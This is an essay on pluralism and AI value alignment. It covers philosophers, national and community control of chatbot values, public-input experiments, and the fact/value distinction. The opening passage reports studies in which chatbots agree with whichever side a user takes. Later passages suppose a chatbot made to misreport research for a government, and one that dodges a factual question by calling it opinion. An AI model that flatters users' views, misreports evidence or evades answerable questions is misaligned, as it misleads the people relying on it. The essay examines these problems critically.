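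Flattery can also hide disagreement. In *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026) point out that a chatbot could agree with every supporter and every opponent of a policy. Its answers would look balanced overall, but no user would see an opposing view. In their small test on contested questions (198 cases for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 100 for GPT-4o), both models tended to follow the user's opinion and scored poorly on whether they changed position for good reasons. The researchers trace their ideal of visible disagreement to Berlin, Bernard Williams and the later Rawls. Mouffe seems a better source, because Rawls wanted to keep some doctrinal disputes out of decisions about basic laws.

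Adversaries, in Mouffe's sense, share a commitment to liberty and equality but disagree about what these mean. That leaves open how to treat a government that rejects both. She accepts that a democracy must exclude some positions, but insists that the choice of which to exclude is political and cannot be settled by neutral reasoning. Her position is candid but offers little guidance to a developer who has to decide which views a chatbot should treat as legitimate.

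### Thin rules and unforced agreement

The American political theorist Michael Walzer opens *Thick and Thin* (1994) with television pictures of a 1989 march in Prague, where some marchers carried signs that said "Truth" or "Justice". Walzer understood the signs at once. The marchers wanted leaders who didn't lie to them and newspapers they could believe; they weren't defending a theory of truth. Walzer calls the morality that strangers can recognise in this way "thin". It is part of each society's "thick" morality, a detailed code that makes full sense only in light of that society's history and institutions.

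In Walzer's terms, marriage belongs mostly to thick morality, so local versions of an AI system could take different views of it. But no version could be allowed to help a government deceive its citizens about whom it had arrested. Of the philosophers discussed here, Walzer gives the most direct support to a shared factual basis, because his thin morality includes a demand for truth that doesn't depend on liberal institutions.

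Thin morality helps less with harder questions. The Prague marchers also wanted an end to arbitrary arrests, but people will disagree about whether the arrest of a same-sex couple is arbitrary or a legitimate use of local law. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *Societal and technological progress*, go further and argue that people can't tell, from within their own culture, which of their principles other cultures share. The Prague march suggests that they sometimes can, at least in clear cases.

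The Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor looked for agreement that nobody has to impose. In a 1990s essay on human rights, he separated a norm of conduct from the legal form that enforces it and the beliefs that justify it. People can share the norm and differ about the rest. Reform-minded Buddhists in Thailand, for example, came to support human rights and democracy through their commitment to non-violence and the idea that each person is responsible for their own enlightenment. They didn't need the Western view of the individual as a bearer of rights.

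A norm against violence towards gay people could gain support in the same way, from Buddhist non-violence, Christian mercy or a secular belief in personal freedom. Local versions of a chatbot could defend the norm in terms their users find convincing. But there is no such agreement on marriage, or even on decriminalising same-sex relationships. Taylor expected societies to reach some agreements only after they understood each other better. Waiting for that does little for people now in prison for same-sex relationships, though he could answer that rules imposed from abroad often provoke a backlash against the people they are meant to protect.

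### Gabriel's search for fair principles

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) applies Rawls's approach to AI. He argues that developers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than look for the true moral theory and build it into machines. Even someone who had found that theory could not convince everyone by evidence and reason alone, so encoding it would mean imposing it on people who remained unconvinced.

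Gabriel thinks aligning each system with the principles of the society that uses it works only up to a point. Some societies endorse oppressive practices, and allowing all of these would require what he calls a naive form of cultural relativism. Groups with decent but different moral views also come into conflict, which agreement within each group may not prevent. He adds that AI, like the internet, may be hard to divide along national lines. This last objection has weakened since 2020, because companies can now give a single model different values in each market.

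Gabriel therefore considers global principles, starting with human rights, which have support in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought. But he acknowledges that rights against violence and interference, though widely supported, don't specify what an assistant should aim for, and that rights to goods such as health care have less support. Human rights doctrine is also mainly about how states treat individuals, so it must be adapted before it can guide a machine. Since published codes of AI ethics also obscure disagreements and leave out much of the world, he concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI may be premature.

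Gabriel's next proposal uses Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their place in society or their own moral beliefs. He suggests that they would want AI to be safe and probably under human control, and that they might insist that it benefit the worst-off. *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* tested part of this in five experiments with about 2,500 participants. People who didn't know their position in a group were more likely than those who did to want an AI assistant to help the worst-off members first. However, participants still knew their own moral and religious beliefs, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people of different religions would agree.

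Bashir, writing on a personal website, objects that Gabriel starts from liberal-democratic categories. This is the most serious problem with the proposal, because the idea of free and equal individuals choosing principles together leaves out people who think that social order comes from God or the cosmos. Gabriel could reply that every procedure needs a starting point and that equality favours no party's doctrine over another's. He also allows that non-liberal societies may reach an overlapping consensus of their own. Still, someone who believes in a sacred hierarchy has no reason to see equality as neutral.

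### Fair processes and hidden choices

In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), Gabriel and Geoff Keeling criticise two common views of what an AI system should aim for. One is that it should follow human intentions, and the other is that it should be "helpful, honest and harmless", a formula popular with developers. Neither gives enough guidance when a system affects people whose interests conflict, or gives those people a reason to accept the outcome. Gabriel and Keeling propose aligning AI with principles that emerge from fair processes, which may produce different principles for different settings. A process fair to secular and religious citizens might, for instance, let a religious school's chatbot teach the school's doctrine of marriage but require a public registry's chatbot to serve every couple the law allows to marry.

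In *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov examined three current alignment methods: crowdsourced moral judgements, training on raters' preferences, and training on written principles. They argue that where reasonable people disagree, none of these methods gives users a good reason to think a model's moral answer is correct, or to accept it as politically legitimate.

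It is harder to say what would make a process fair. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that adding up people's views only moves moral judgement somewhere else, often out of sight. A vote on how a chatbot should discuss marriage would come out differently if the voters were all Nigerians, all Africans or all users of the product, and someone has to choose among these groups on moral grounds. The objection is strongest against simple vote-counting. Gabriel and Keeling can reply that a fair process also requires public reasons and could let the losers reopen a decision, but somebody still has to design the first round.

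Kasirzadeh's *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024) separates two levels of decision. At the first level, developers decide what counts as a value, whom to ask, how to measure the answers and how to resolve conflicts. The second level concerns who has the authority to make those choices, and by what procedure. In a talk the same year, Kasirzadeh said that many projects on "pluralistic" AI had no basis in theories of pluralism and made first-level choices somewhat at random. The result may be "value-washing", in which a company consults a varied group about minor matters but keeps a single view on the important ones. For example, a company might let each country choose how formally its chatbot speaks but decide at headquarters how every chatbot discusses marriage.

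The second level can lead to a regress, since someone must also decide who may settle questions of authority. Kasirzadeh suggests that developers publish "value cards" that set out their choices. These wouldn't end the regress, but they would let outsiders see where it stopped and object. A more doubtful claim is that trying to agree on pluralism as a universally good approach contradicts pluralism. Berlin's pluralism is a thesis about values, and everyone could accept it without contradiction, just as everyone could agree that there are many languages. Only someone who also holds that no view about values is better than its rivals would contradict themselves, and that position is closer to relativism.

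### Giving up on convergence

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, reject an assumption they find in much AI safety research, that rational agents with enough time, information and freedom from bias would end up with the same values. They call this the Axiom of Rational Convergence and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but consistent geometry. Leibo and colleagues assume instead that disagreement will last, and ask how people can live together despite it.

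They compare society to a patchwork quilt, an image from the philosopher Richard Rorty. Courts, legislatures and habits of compromise are the stitches that hold it together, whether or not people agree on fundamentals. When a religious baker refuses to make a cake for a same-sex wedding, the baker and the customers may never agree, but a court can give a ruling that both obey. They argue that AI systems should likewise learn what is appropriate in each setting. Communities would customise the systems, which would keep adapting to feedback, and users, app developers, regulators and others would each have some authority over them. A chatbot for the baker's church and another for a gay rights group could give opposite advice about the cake.

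The evidence for lasting disagreement is good, but it doesn't show that all sides are equally right, since people can persist in a mistake. The greater weakness is that Leibo and colleagues judge arrangements mainly by whether they prevent destabilising conflict. They cite the enforcement of school desegregation in the United States as a case where the state made people obey a law they disliked. But in 1957 President Eisenhower had to send troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, to get nine Black students into a high school. Someone whose chief aim was to avoid conflict could have advised leaving the schools segregated. Leibo and colleagues might answer that segregation would eventually have caused conflict anyway, but it was unjust even in towns where it was stable.

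The paper rejects the charge of relativism and calls its position pragmatism. It would let communities customise AI only within "broader societal constraints", with the provider of the underlying model keeping basic safety guardrails. It also notes that extreme acts such as war crimes are widely condemned. These limits rule out the worst cases. But whoever sets them must decide whether, say, a chatbot may help the police find same-sex couples, and they cannot settle that for every community by appealing to any one set of customs.

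Leibo and colleagues also extend their argument from values to facts. They write that what people call facts depends on norms of evidence that are "just as culturally contingent as any other kind of norm". If so, systems from different cultures might report the same study and have no common way to judge it. Yet the paper calls this view "empirically justified" and defends it with research on how people acquire cultural knowledge. On that view, a reader with other norms of evidence would have no reason to accept the research. The paper later separates disagreements that better information could resolve from those that stem from incompatible values, which restores much of the distinction between fact and opinion that it had rejected.

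## Who is entitled to choose the values: states, communities or users

If communities may customise AI systems, as Leibo and colleagues propose, someone has to decide for each community. Governments usually claim that role. They can defend the claim with an argument from self-determination, the right of a people to run its own affairs:

1. A political community may shape its common institutions by its own values.
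2. A widely used AI system is one of those institutions.
3. The government speaks for the community.

If all three premises hold, a government may choose the values of the AI systems in its territory.

### What self-determination protects

In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) looks for the value behind the first premise by asking why colonial rule was wrong. She argues that people want to be "makers" of their institutions as well as "takers" who benefit from them, and that colonial subjects couldn't see their rulers' institutions as a shared project. Colonial governments also treated people unjustly. In the Congo Free State, for example, King Leopold's officials held families hostage until the men delivered their quota of rubber. But injustice can't be the whole explanation, because most people think colonial subjects would have had a complaint even against a government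 that respected basic human rights. Stilz considers their lack of a vote a better explanation, but too narrow.

A foreign chatbot can also leave its users with no say in its values, even when its advice is good. Nigerians who receive American-sounding advice about their families, for example, had no part in deciding what the chatbot would emphasize. They have a legitimate complaint, though a much weaker one than a colonial subject's, because nobody forces them to use the chatbot.

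David Miller, a British political philosopher, objects that theories like Stilz's need a definition of "the people". If a shared culture defines them, the theory becomes a form of nationalism, and if their acceptance of the government does, it becomes voluntarism, which rests political authority on individual consent. The objection matters for AI because a chatbot can have "national values" only if there is a nation that holds them. Stilz rejects nationalism. She argues that a government that privileges one culture devalues citizens of other cultures, and that it should give each group some recognition, such as through bilingual schools. Her version of the first premise therefore wouldn't justify a national chatbot that presents the majority's religion as the country's outlook.

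### Is a chatbot a common institution?

Some AI systems clearly belong to a community's institutions. *‘Sovereign AI’ is really about having a choice* (Gordon, 2026) describes Votee AI, a Hong Kong company that trained a Cantonese model for about $250,000. Its founder, Pak-Sun Ting, says that schools, health services and the police all work in Cantonese. If a public school uses such a model to teach history, the people responsible for the school may decide how it teaches.

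An app on a private phone usually isn't a common institution. But if most people in a country relied on one app for news and advice, it could affect public life as much as schools do. The second premise therefore holds only for some systems, depending on how people use them and how easily they can switch.

A good case for a national AI system may have little to do with values. According to Gordon, European governments mainly want sovereign AI to keep personal data at home, while those in the Middle East and much of Asia want a local industry. Smaller economies fear that a foreign supplier could cut them off. None of these aims requires control over a model's opinions. Having a national model also does not mean that a country's people chose its values. In September 2026 Humain, a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, introduced an Arabic model that the Chinese developer MiniMax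 had built.

### Does the government speak for the community?

A government could claim to speak for its people because they share its values. Researchers can test this with the intraclass correlation (ICC), which measures how much of the variation in people's answers lies between countries:

ICC = variation between countries ÷ (variation between countries + variation within countries)

Palikot, Haas and Kryś (2025), in *Progressing Discourse from “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”*, used World Values Survey answers from 87,882 people in 59 countries to calculate how much of the variation in answers was between countries (the intraclass correlation, or ICC). The average was 31 per cent for questions about sexuality, 26 per cent for religion, 17 per cent for migration, 13 per cent for the economy and 9 per cent for science and technology. Even on sexuality, more than two-thirds of the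 variation was among people in the same country.

*Differences in work values* (2014) similarly finds that about 85 per cent of the variation in Hofstede's work values lies within countries, although AI researchers often use those values to define national cultures. In *Whence differences in value priorities?* (2011), Fischer and Schwartz analysed three sets of surveys, the largest with 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement across countries about which values matter most.

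Same-sex marriage is therefore an unusually divisive example, and Sweden and Nigeria are an extreme pair. Pew found 92 per cent in favour in Sweden and 2 per cent in Nigeria. In a group with equal numbers of Swedes and Nigerians, the difference between the countries would account for about 81 per cent of the variation in answers. National averages can still differ noticeably when this share, the ICC, is low. At an ICC of 15 per cent, the standard deviation of the country averages is about 0.39 times that of all individual answers.

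An elected government can speak for a divided country because the losers had a vote and may win next time, but it can't claim to pass on values that everyone shares. A government that doesn't hold free elections has to rely on that claim, which the surveys contradict.

Even a government that tries to follow the majority may not know what the majority's values require. Van der Vossen (2016), in *Self-Determination and Moral Variation*, shows this with an example about property and redistribution, and notes that any set of logically linked beliefs will do. Suppose that three citizens would allow same-sex marriage only if they accept both of two claims:

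| | Marriage law should depend on what is good for children | Children do as well with same-sex couples | The state should allow same-sex marriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizen 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Citizen 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Citizen 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each citizen is consistent, but the majority accepts both claims and rejects what follows from them. A chatbot that gave the majority's answer to each question would contradict itself. Someone has to decide whether the majority's reasons or its conclusion should count, and the vote can't settle that. The middle column contains a factual claim, so a government that wanted to keep the majority's conclusion could make the chatbot consistent by having it misreport the research on children.

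Van der Vossen thinks groups can develop their own moral codes by resolving such conflicts, but concludes that this doesn't happen within states. That may be too strong, since parliaments and courts do reconcile laws with the reasons for them. But they usually do so in public, unlike a ministry that privately approves a chatbot's answers.

### Minorities within nations

The Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka argues on liberal grounds that a country owes its cultural minorities special protection as a matter of equality, because their access to their own culture is less secure than the majority's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks this access matters because people's self-respect is tied to the respect their culture receives, and because giving up a culture is very hard.

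Kymlicka distinguishes external protections, which shield a group from the decisions of the larger society, from internal restrictions, which limit the freedom of the group's own members. *Liberal Multiculturalism Reconsidered* quotes his view that external protections are "clearly justified" within a liberal theory of equality such as Rawls's. Public money for a Welsh-language model would be an external protection, while a religious community's chatbot that hid helplines from a gay teenager would be an internal restriction.

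The same test applies to nations. A small country that pays for a model in its own language is protecting itself from outside pressure. China's rule against answers that harm the national image mainly limits what Chinese citizens can read, so it is an internal restriction even if officials present it as a defence against foreign influence. Some critics reply that some cultures can't survive unless they restrict their members. If so, Kymlicka's liberalism implies that the members may let the culture change.

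Developers can also exclude minorities' views unintentionally. When they ask several people to label a text as offensive or harmless, they often keep only the majority's label. *Building AI for the pluralistic society* (Davani and Prabhakaran, 2025) reports that Black raters in one dataset agreed with the majority label significantly less often than others. In another, South Asian women were 53 per cent less likely than white men to rate a conversation as safe. Davani and Prabhakaran recommend that developers keep each person's rating, and have helped collect such ratings from over 4,000 people in 21 countries. But they also say that a universal baseline, such as human rights, may sometimes be preferable to adapting AI to local values.

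Giving each community its own version would raise a practical problem because models have learned little about most communities. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) tested 17 models on discussions from 6,919 Reddit communities. Given an average of four options, the best model picked the answer a community preferred only 40 per cent of the time, and models did worse on smaller communities. A small minority could therefore win the right to its own version and get one that misrepresents its views.

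### A state where most residents are not citizens

In the United Arab Emirates, "the community" could mean the citizens or everyone who lives there. Officials estimated that about 950,000 of the country's 8.3 million residents were citizens in 2010. The population has since grown to about 11 million, and estimates still put citizens at little more than a tenth of it. Most other residents came for work, many of them from South Asia, and very few can become citizens. Even citizens have limited power. Voters selected by the rulers choose half the members of an advisory council, and the rulers appoint the rest.

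If the government sets the values for an Emirati version of ChatGPT, it could follow the culture of its citizens or consider everyone who lives in the country. The all-affected principle supports the second option. Stilz, in *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, defines it as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to participate in making it. She sees problems with the principle, and Emiratis would have an obvious objection, because foreign residents would outnumber them by roughly eight to one. But her definition allows weighting votes by how much a decision affects each person, so someone who stays for six months could count for less than someone who stays for life.

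Kymlicka's distinction helps only partly here. Emiratis are a minority in their own country and have reason to want an assistant that speaks their dialect and knows their customs. But unlike most minorities, they have a state to protect them. Foreign workers are neither members of the group nor outsiders in the usual sense, since they live under its laws. An assistant that reflects Emirati customs does them little harm, but they would lose much more if it avoided questions about their rights. A construction worker who asks in Hindi whether an employer may keep his passport needs an accurate account of the law, whatever values the assistant reflects.

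### Letting users choose

Since people within a country disagree so much, each user could choose their own assistant's values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want an answer that draws on their faith, and others would want a secular one. Both could get the answer they want without a national vote.

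A survey by Zhang and colleagues supports the case for individual choice. They recruited 3,000 people in each of five countries (the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India) and showed each person answers to 20 everyday requests, such as help with a wedding toast. For most requests, the answers differed on one of the two Inglehart–Welzel axes. Preferences varied widely within each country but followed a similar pattern in all five, so knowing a person's country would give a developer little help in predicting which answer they wanted. The researchers suspect the countries were similar because the requests weren't political, so the result may not hold for questions about marriage law.

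They also report that the English answers of 21 models matched only 41 per cent of people's preferences. That figure excludes every case in which someone chose the fourth answer on offer, a Llama model's default. Americans chose the default 61 per cent of the time and Indians 35 per cent. Many people, especially Americans, were evidently content with it, though they may have liked its style more than its values.

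In 2023 Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues proposed "personalisation within bounds", in which governments set outer limits that nobody may override, companies can add their own restrictions, and users adapt the model within both. For instance, the outer limits might forbid help with violence but let a user ask for advice that puts family before career. The scheme allows for individual differences, but someone still has to set the limits, and the self-determination argument applies to that choice too.

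The main drawback of personalised values is that people may hear only what they already believe. Someone who chose "traditional values" and asked about the children of same-sex couples could be told about Regnerus's findings but not about the Dutch registers. Vishwarupe and colleagues found that chatbots already tend to follow a user's opinion, and an explicit setting could make this worse. A sensible rule would let users choose what their assistant recommends, but require it to include important evidence against their view when they ask a factual question.

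The user of an AI system does not always choose its values. A husband may set up the family's account, and an employer may configure the assistant its staff use. Many people never change a setting. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) acknowledges that "the defaults of a model are powerful" and gives this as a reason to ask the public about them.

### Asking the public

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants proposed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers turned the statements with broad support into a "public constitution" and trained a model on it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that this model performed as well as or better than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and suggests that this approach could make AI more democratic.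 The experiment showed that public input need not make a model worse, but good performance doesn't establish that the rules had authority over anyone, least of all users outside the United States.

In OpenAI's 2025 study, about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each ranked four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, the document that describes how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Disagreement was concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

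The 80 per cent does not quite amount to public approval of the Model Spec, because participants never reviewed it. The ranking model had also already learned from human preference data, which could have raised the agreement. All participants had to read English. OpenAI then drafted changes and decided internally which to adopt, without checking the final proposals with participants. It lists legitimacy among the study's limitations. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* later said the company was still investing in public feedback.

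Other projects collect preferences for developers to train on. Kirk and colleagues created PRISM, in which participants from many countries talked to 21 models and rated the answers. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Meta, built the larger Community Alignment dataset:

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons between answers | 27,172 | 233,319 |
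| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Samples balanced by age, gender and ethnicity | US and UK (473 people) | US, France, Italy, Brazil and India (2,215 people) |
| Median conversations per person | 6 | 26 |

The answers shown to raters matter as much as who the raters are, because raters can't choose an answer they don't see. When Zhang and colleagues had models write four separate answers to an everyday request, on average only 15 per cent of the sets included one with traditional values. When they asked for "four responses that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60 per cent. They used this second method for Community Alignment.

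Datasets like these record what people like, not which rules they would accept. A devout woman may prefer religious comfort for herself and still oppose a rule that gives it to everyone.

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways for 746 Americans to divide a budget among four AI safety priorities. Participants joined a discussion with four AI agents, had an agent interview them and then speak for them in such a discussion, or gave their views to a single AI model that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for taking part directly, 6.9 for sending an agent and 6.1 for the single model.

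Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68 per cent of the satisfaction gap between the single model and direct discussion. That figure matches one of their three measures, while the standardised results for the other two give about 58 and 40 per cent. People rated agents almost as highly as direct discussion on fairness. But the "direct" discussion involved no other humans, and when the researchers asked participants to compare agents with a discussion among people, they split evenly.

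The agents didn't have equal influence either. In 5,947 simulated discussions, the researchers measured how close each final budget came to what each simulated person wanted:

Similarity = 100 − ½ × (sum of the differences for the four priorities, in percentage points)

Someone who wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent but got 25 per cent for each would score 80. Simulated people scored higher if they told their agents to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents that spoke later had more influence, as did those running on Claude. A public process built this way could favour people who know how to instruct an agent or can afford a better one. Among the human participants, 80 per cent were at least moderately worried about manipulation.

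High satisfaction isn't enough to make a process legitimate, because the people who lose must also find it acceptable. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) reports interviews with participants in processes that varied in whether people could explain their views and see how others had voted. Those who could do neither found the process hollow. Some participants trusted the result because they could see the votes. But one participant's trust depended on the outcome: "when it passed, great; when it fails, I question legitimacy".

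None of the AI companies' projects properly tested this, because no company had promised to adopt the result. In a stronger experiment, a company would let the public decide one disputed default, such as how its chatbot discusses marriage law, and commit in advance to following the decision. Researchers could then ask the losing side whether it accepts the decision, and repeat the experiment in a country where the other side is likely to lose.

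## Can facts be separated from values?

A company might let the public vote on how its chatbot discusses marriage law, but it would hardly hold a vote on which countries allow same-sex marriage. That restriction makes sense only if a chatbot's facts can stay fixed while its values change. The argument that they can is short:

1. People can settle factual claims without relying on value judgements.
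2. Differences in values affect only what people do with the facts, such as what they recommend or condemn.
3. Developers can therefore keep the facts the same in every version of a system and let the values vary.

Some proposals for AI assume that facts can be separated from values. IFIT's *Values in Conflict* (2026) suggests scoring models on how they handle clashes of values. On one criterion, a model gets zero if it treats such a clash as just a matter of facts or of someone "being wrong", so graders have to tell facts and values apart to apply that criterion.

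### Hume's gap between "is" and "ought"

The argument goes back to David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who held that no "ought" follows from an "is". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* states the rule more exactly: apart from trivial cases, a valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have evaluative content in its premises. For example, the Dutch finding that young adults from same-sex families earn as much as their peers doesn't show that the state should allow same-sex marriage. That conclusion also needs a premise such as "the state should allow marriages that do children no harm", which two people can disagree about even if they agree about the earnings.

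Hume's rule blocks inferences from facts to values. The separability argument also requires that values don't decide what counts as a fact. According to *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000), the philosopher Carl Hempel argued in 1965 that a value judgement can neither support a scientific hypothesis nor count against it. For example, hoping that a drug works is not evidence that it does. *Objectivity, value-free science, and inductive risk* (Hoyningen-Huene, 2023) describes a related ideal of value-free science, in which non-scientific values may influence the choice of topics but not the assessment of evidence.

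This doesn't make values arbitrary. In *Truth and Public Reasons*, the American philosopher David Estlund considers the idea that a community's decisions determine what it should do. On that view, Germany was right to invade Belgium because it had decided that it should, which is absurd. A community could likewise choose bad values for its chatbot and still get every fact right.

### Is China an autocracy?

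Hempel's point applies most easily to hypotheses in neutral language, but many questions contain thick concepts, such as "cruel" and "courageous", which both describe and evaluate. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave them that name in 1985. He called their use "guided by the world", because people can apply them correctly or incorrectly, and "action-guiding", because they often give someone a reason to act. "Autocracy" is closer to plain description, and political scientists use it to classify governments, but most people also hear it as a criticism.

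*State media control influences large language models* reports a test using such a word. The researchers posed the question "Is China an autocracy?" in Chinese to the original Llama 2 and to the three versions they had trained further on Chinese text.

| Extra training text | Verdict | What the model added |
|---|---|---|
| None | Autocratic | The central government holds the power |
| Ordinary web pages | Autocratic | China has a unitary political system, and the Communist Party leads the government |
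| Unscripted state-controlled news | Not autocratic | China is a unitary socialist state with a hybrid system, including a separation of party and government |
| Articles scripted by the state | Not autocratic, but democratic | The socialist system "fully reflects people's democracy" |

Some details the models added are irrelevant to the question. For example, two of the models described China as a unitary state, meaning that its regions get their powers from the central government, but they gave opposite verdicts. France and Japan are also unitary, so being unitary doesn't make a country autocratic.

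The models also gave contradictory answers on a matter of fact. The one trained on web pages answered that the party leads the government, and the one trained on unscripted news answered that the party and the government are separate. The second answer is wrong, because the party chooses China's senior officials, and since 2018 the constitution has described the party's leadership as the defining feature of Chinese socialism. A person could check this without having an opinion on whether party rule is good.

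The answer from the model trained on scripted articles is harder to assess, since it doesn't deny that the party rules. In official Chinese usage, a system can be democratic because it serves the people, whether or not voters can replace their leaders. In 1938 the American philosopher Charles Stevenson called this sort of move a persuasive definition, in which the speaker changes what a word describes but keeps the praise attached to it.

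Someone who wants to keep the facts fixed can reply by separating what the word "autocracy" describes from the judgment it carries. A developer could replace the question of whether China is an autocracy with two narrower ones for every version to answer: whether voters can remove the national leaders, and whether a party that opposes the Communist Party can compete for power. The answer to both is no. Each version could then add its own view of whether this is a bad way to run a country.

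The British philosopher Philippa Foot would have doubted that a description can be separated so easily from a value judgement. In 1958 she argued that an act that causes offence by showing a lack of respect is rude, and that calling it rude condemns it. A value judgement would then follow from a description, contrary to Hume. But by the same reasoning, anyone who agrees that something is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd, and so condemn it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, people can accept the description without condemning the display. Likewise, a supporter of one-party rule can agree that Chinese voters can't remove their leaders and see nothing wrong with that.

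### Words that resist splitting

The split works fairly well for "autocracy" because people can say what the descriptive part is. Putnam (2004), in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, argues that it fails for "cruel". R. M. Hare, who thought such words could be split, seemed to suggest "causing deep suffering" as the description. But before anaesthetics, surgeons caused terrible pain without normally being cruel. And a person who deliberately corrupts a gifted youngster to stop them fulfilling their talent may be very cruel even if the victim never feels obvious pain. A better description would have to deal with both cases, and it is hard to see how anyone could write one without already knowing what is cruel.

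John McDowell, a South African philosopher, argued more broadly from such examples that someone who didn't understand the point of condemning cruelty couldn't predict how other people would apply the word to new cases, so no neutral description can replace it. Philosophers still dispute this. Some reply that "selfish", for instance, could mean "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first", which leaves the details to each case. A word may also have a definition that nobody has managed to state.

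However, chatbots can share a factual basis without a perfect definition of cruelty. If two chatbots disagree about whether an amputation in 1840 was cruel, both can still report that the surgeon operated without anaesthetic, that the patient agreed, and that the patient would probably have died otherwise. Those facts show users what the disagreement is about, even though they don't define cruelty. Similarly, a chatbot that rejects the concept of blasphemy can still report that a court convicted someone of it.

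Putnam thinks people must be able to identify with an evaluative point of view, at least in imagination, to use a thick concept well, but they don't have to act on it. A historian can describe a king as exceptionally cruel to explain why his subjects rebelled. A language model trained on text from many societies might similarly learn to use "lewd" as strict moralists do, without recommending their morality.

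The objection is stronger when it concerns which facts to report. A person with no grasp of cruelty might record how much pain a victim felt and leave out the ruined talent. Thick concepts help people notice what matters, so systems that use different ones may report different facts about the same event.

Treating every question with a loaded word as a matter of opinion would also be a mistake. Putnam complains that the distinction between facts and values too often serves as a "discussion-stopper". A chatbot that refused to say whether China is an autocracy, calling that a value judgement, would be avoiding a question that evidence can largely answer. It could instead state a definition and apply it. If an autocracy is a state whose people can't vote their rulers out, China is one, and versions of the chatbot with opposite values can all say so.

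Developers might avoid these problems by using a stricter idea of fact, but a factual basis limited to physics would not cover elections, marriages or droughts. Williams thought that only an ideal physics would describe the world independently of anyone's perspective. Putnam objects that on this view even "grass is green" is true only from a local perspective.

### How sure is sure enough?

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that a question can be free of loaded words and still require a value judgement. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses, but evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. That decision depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Hempel later called this problem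 inductive risk.

Suppose that a town asks whether a chemical in its drinking water is hazardous, and the studies put the probability at *p*. If the town declares a hazard and there is none, the false alarm has a cost *F*. If it declares no hazard and there is one, the miss has a cost *M*. The expected cost of declaring a hazard is (1 − *p*) × *F*, and the expected cost of not declaring one is *p* × *M*. Declaring a hazard is the cheaper choice when

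*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

Suppose two towns have read the same studies and agree that *p* is 0.3. The first can easily bring in other water, so it rates a miss as nine times as bad as a false alarm. The second has no other supply and rates the two errors as equally bad.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Declare a hazard above | Expected cost of declaring | Expected cost of not declaring | Decision |
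|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First town | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Declare |
| Second town | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Don't declare |

If each town has a chatbot that must answer yes or no, they will contradict each other even though neither has misread the evidence. The second premise of the separability argument then fails, because a difference in values has changed the factual answer as well as the advice.

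Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replies that scientists shouldn't accept or reject hypotheses. He imagines a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The same probability of safety could be high enough for a vet to give the vaccine to a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to give it to a child. The scientist should therefore report the probability and let the vet and the doctor each decide. By the same reasoning, both towns' chatbots should report a 30 per cent chance of a hazard and differ only in their advice. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does something similar when it attaches defined probabilities to words such as "likely".

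Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.3 has to accept the hypothesis that the probability is 0.3, so the same question arises again. Jeffrey answered that scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he counted this among the most serious difficulties for his view and conceded that they might be fatal. He also admitted that physics books list Maxwell's equations as laws without giving their probabilities.

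Rudner is right that value judgements never disappear completely, but reporting probabilities makes them matter much less. An error in the estimate changes a decision only if it moves the estimate across someone's threshold. If the true figure could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.4, the first town should still declare a hazard and the second should not, so they have no reason to argue about the exact number. If it could be as low as 0.05, better studies might change the first town's decision, but both chatbots can report that range too.

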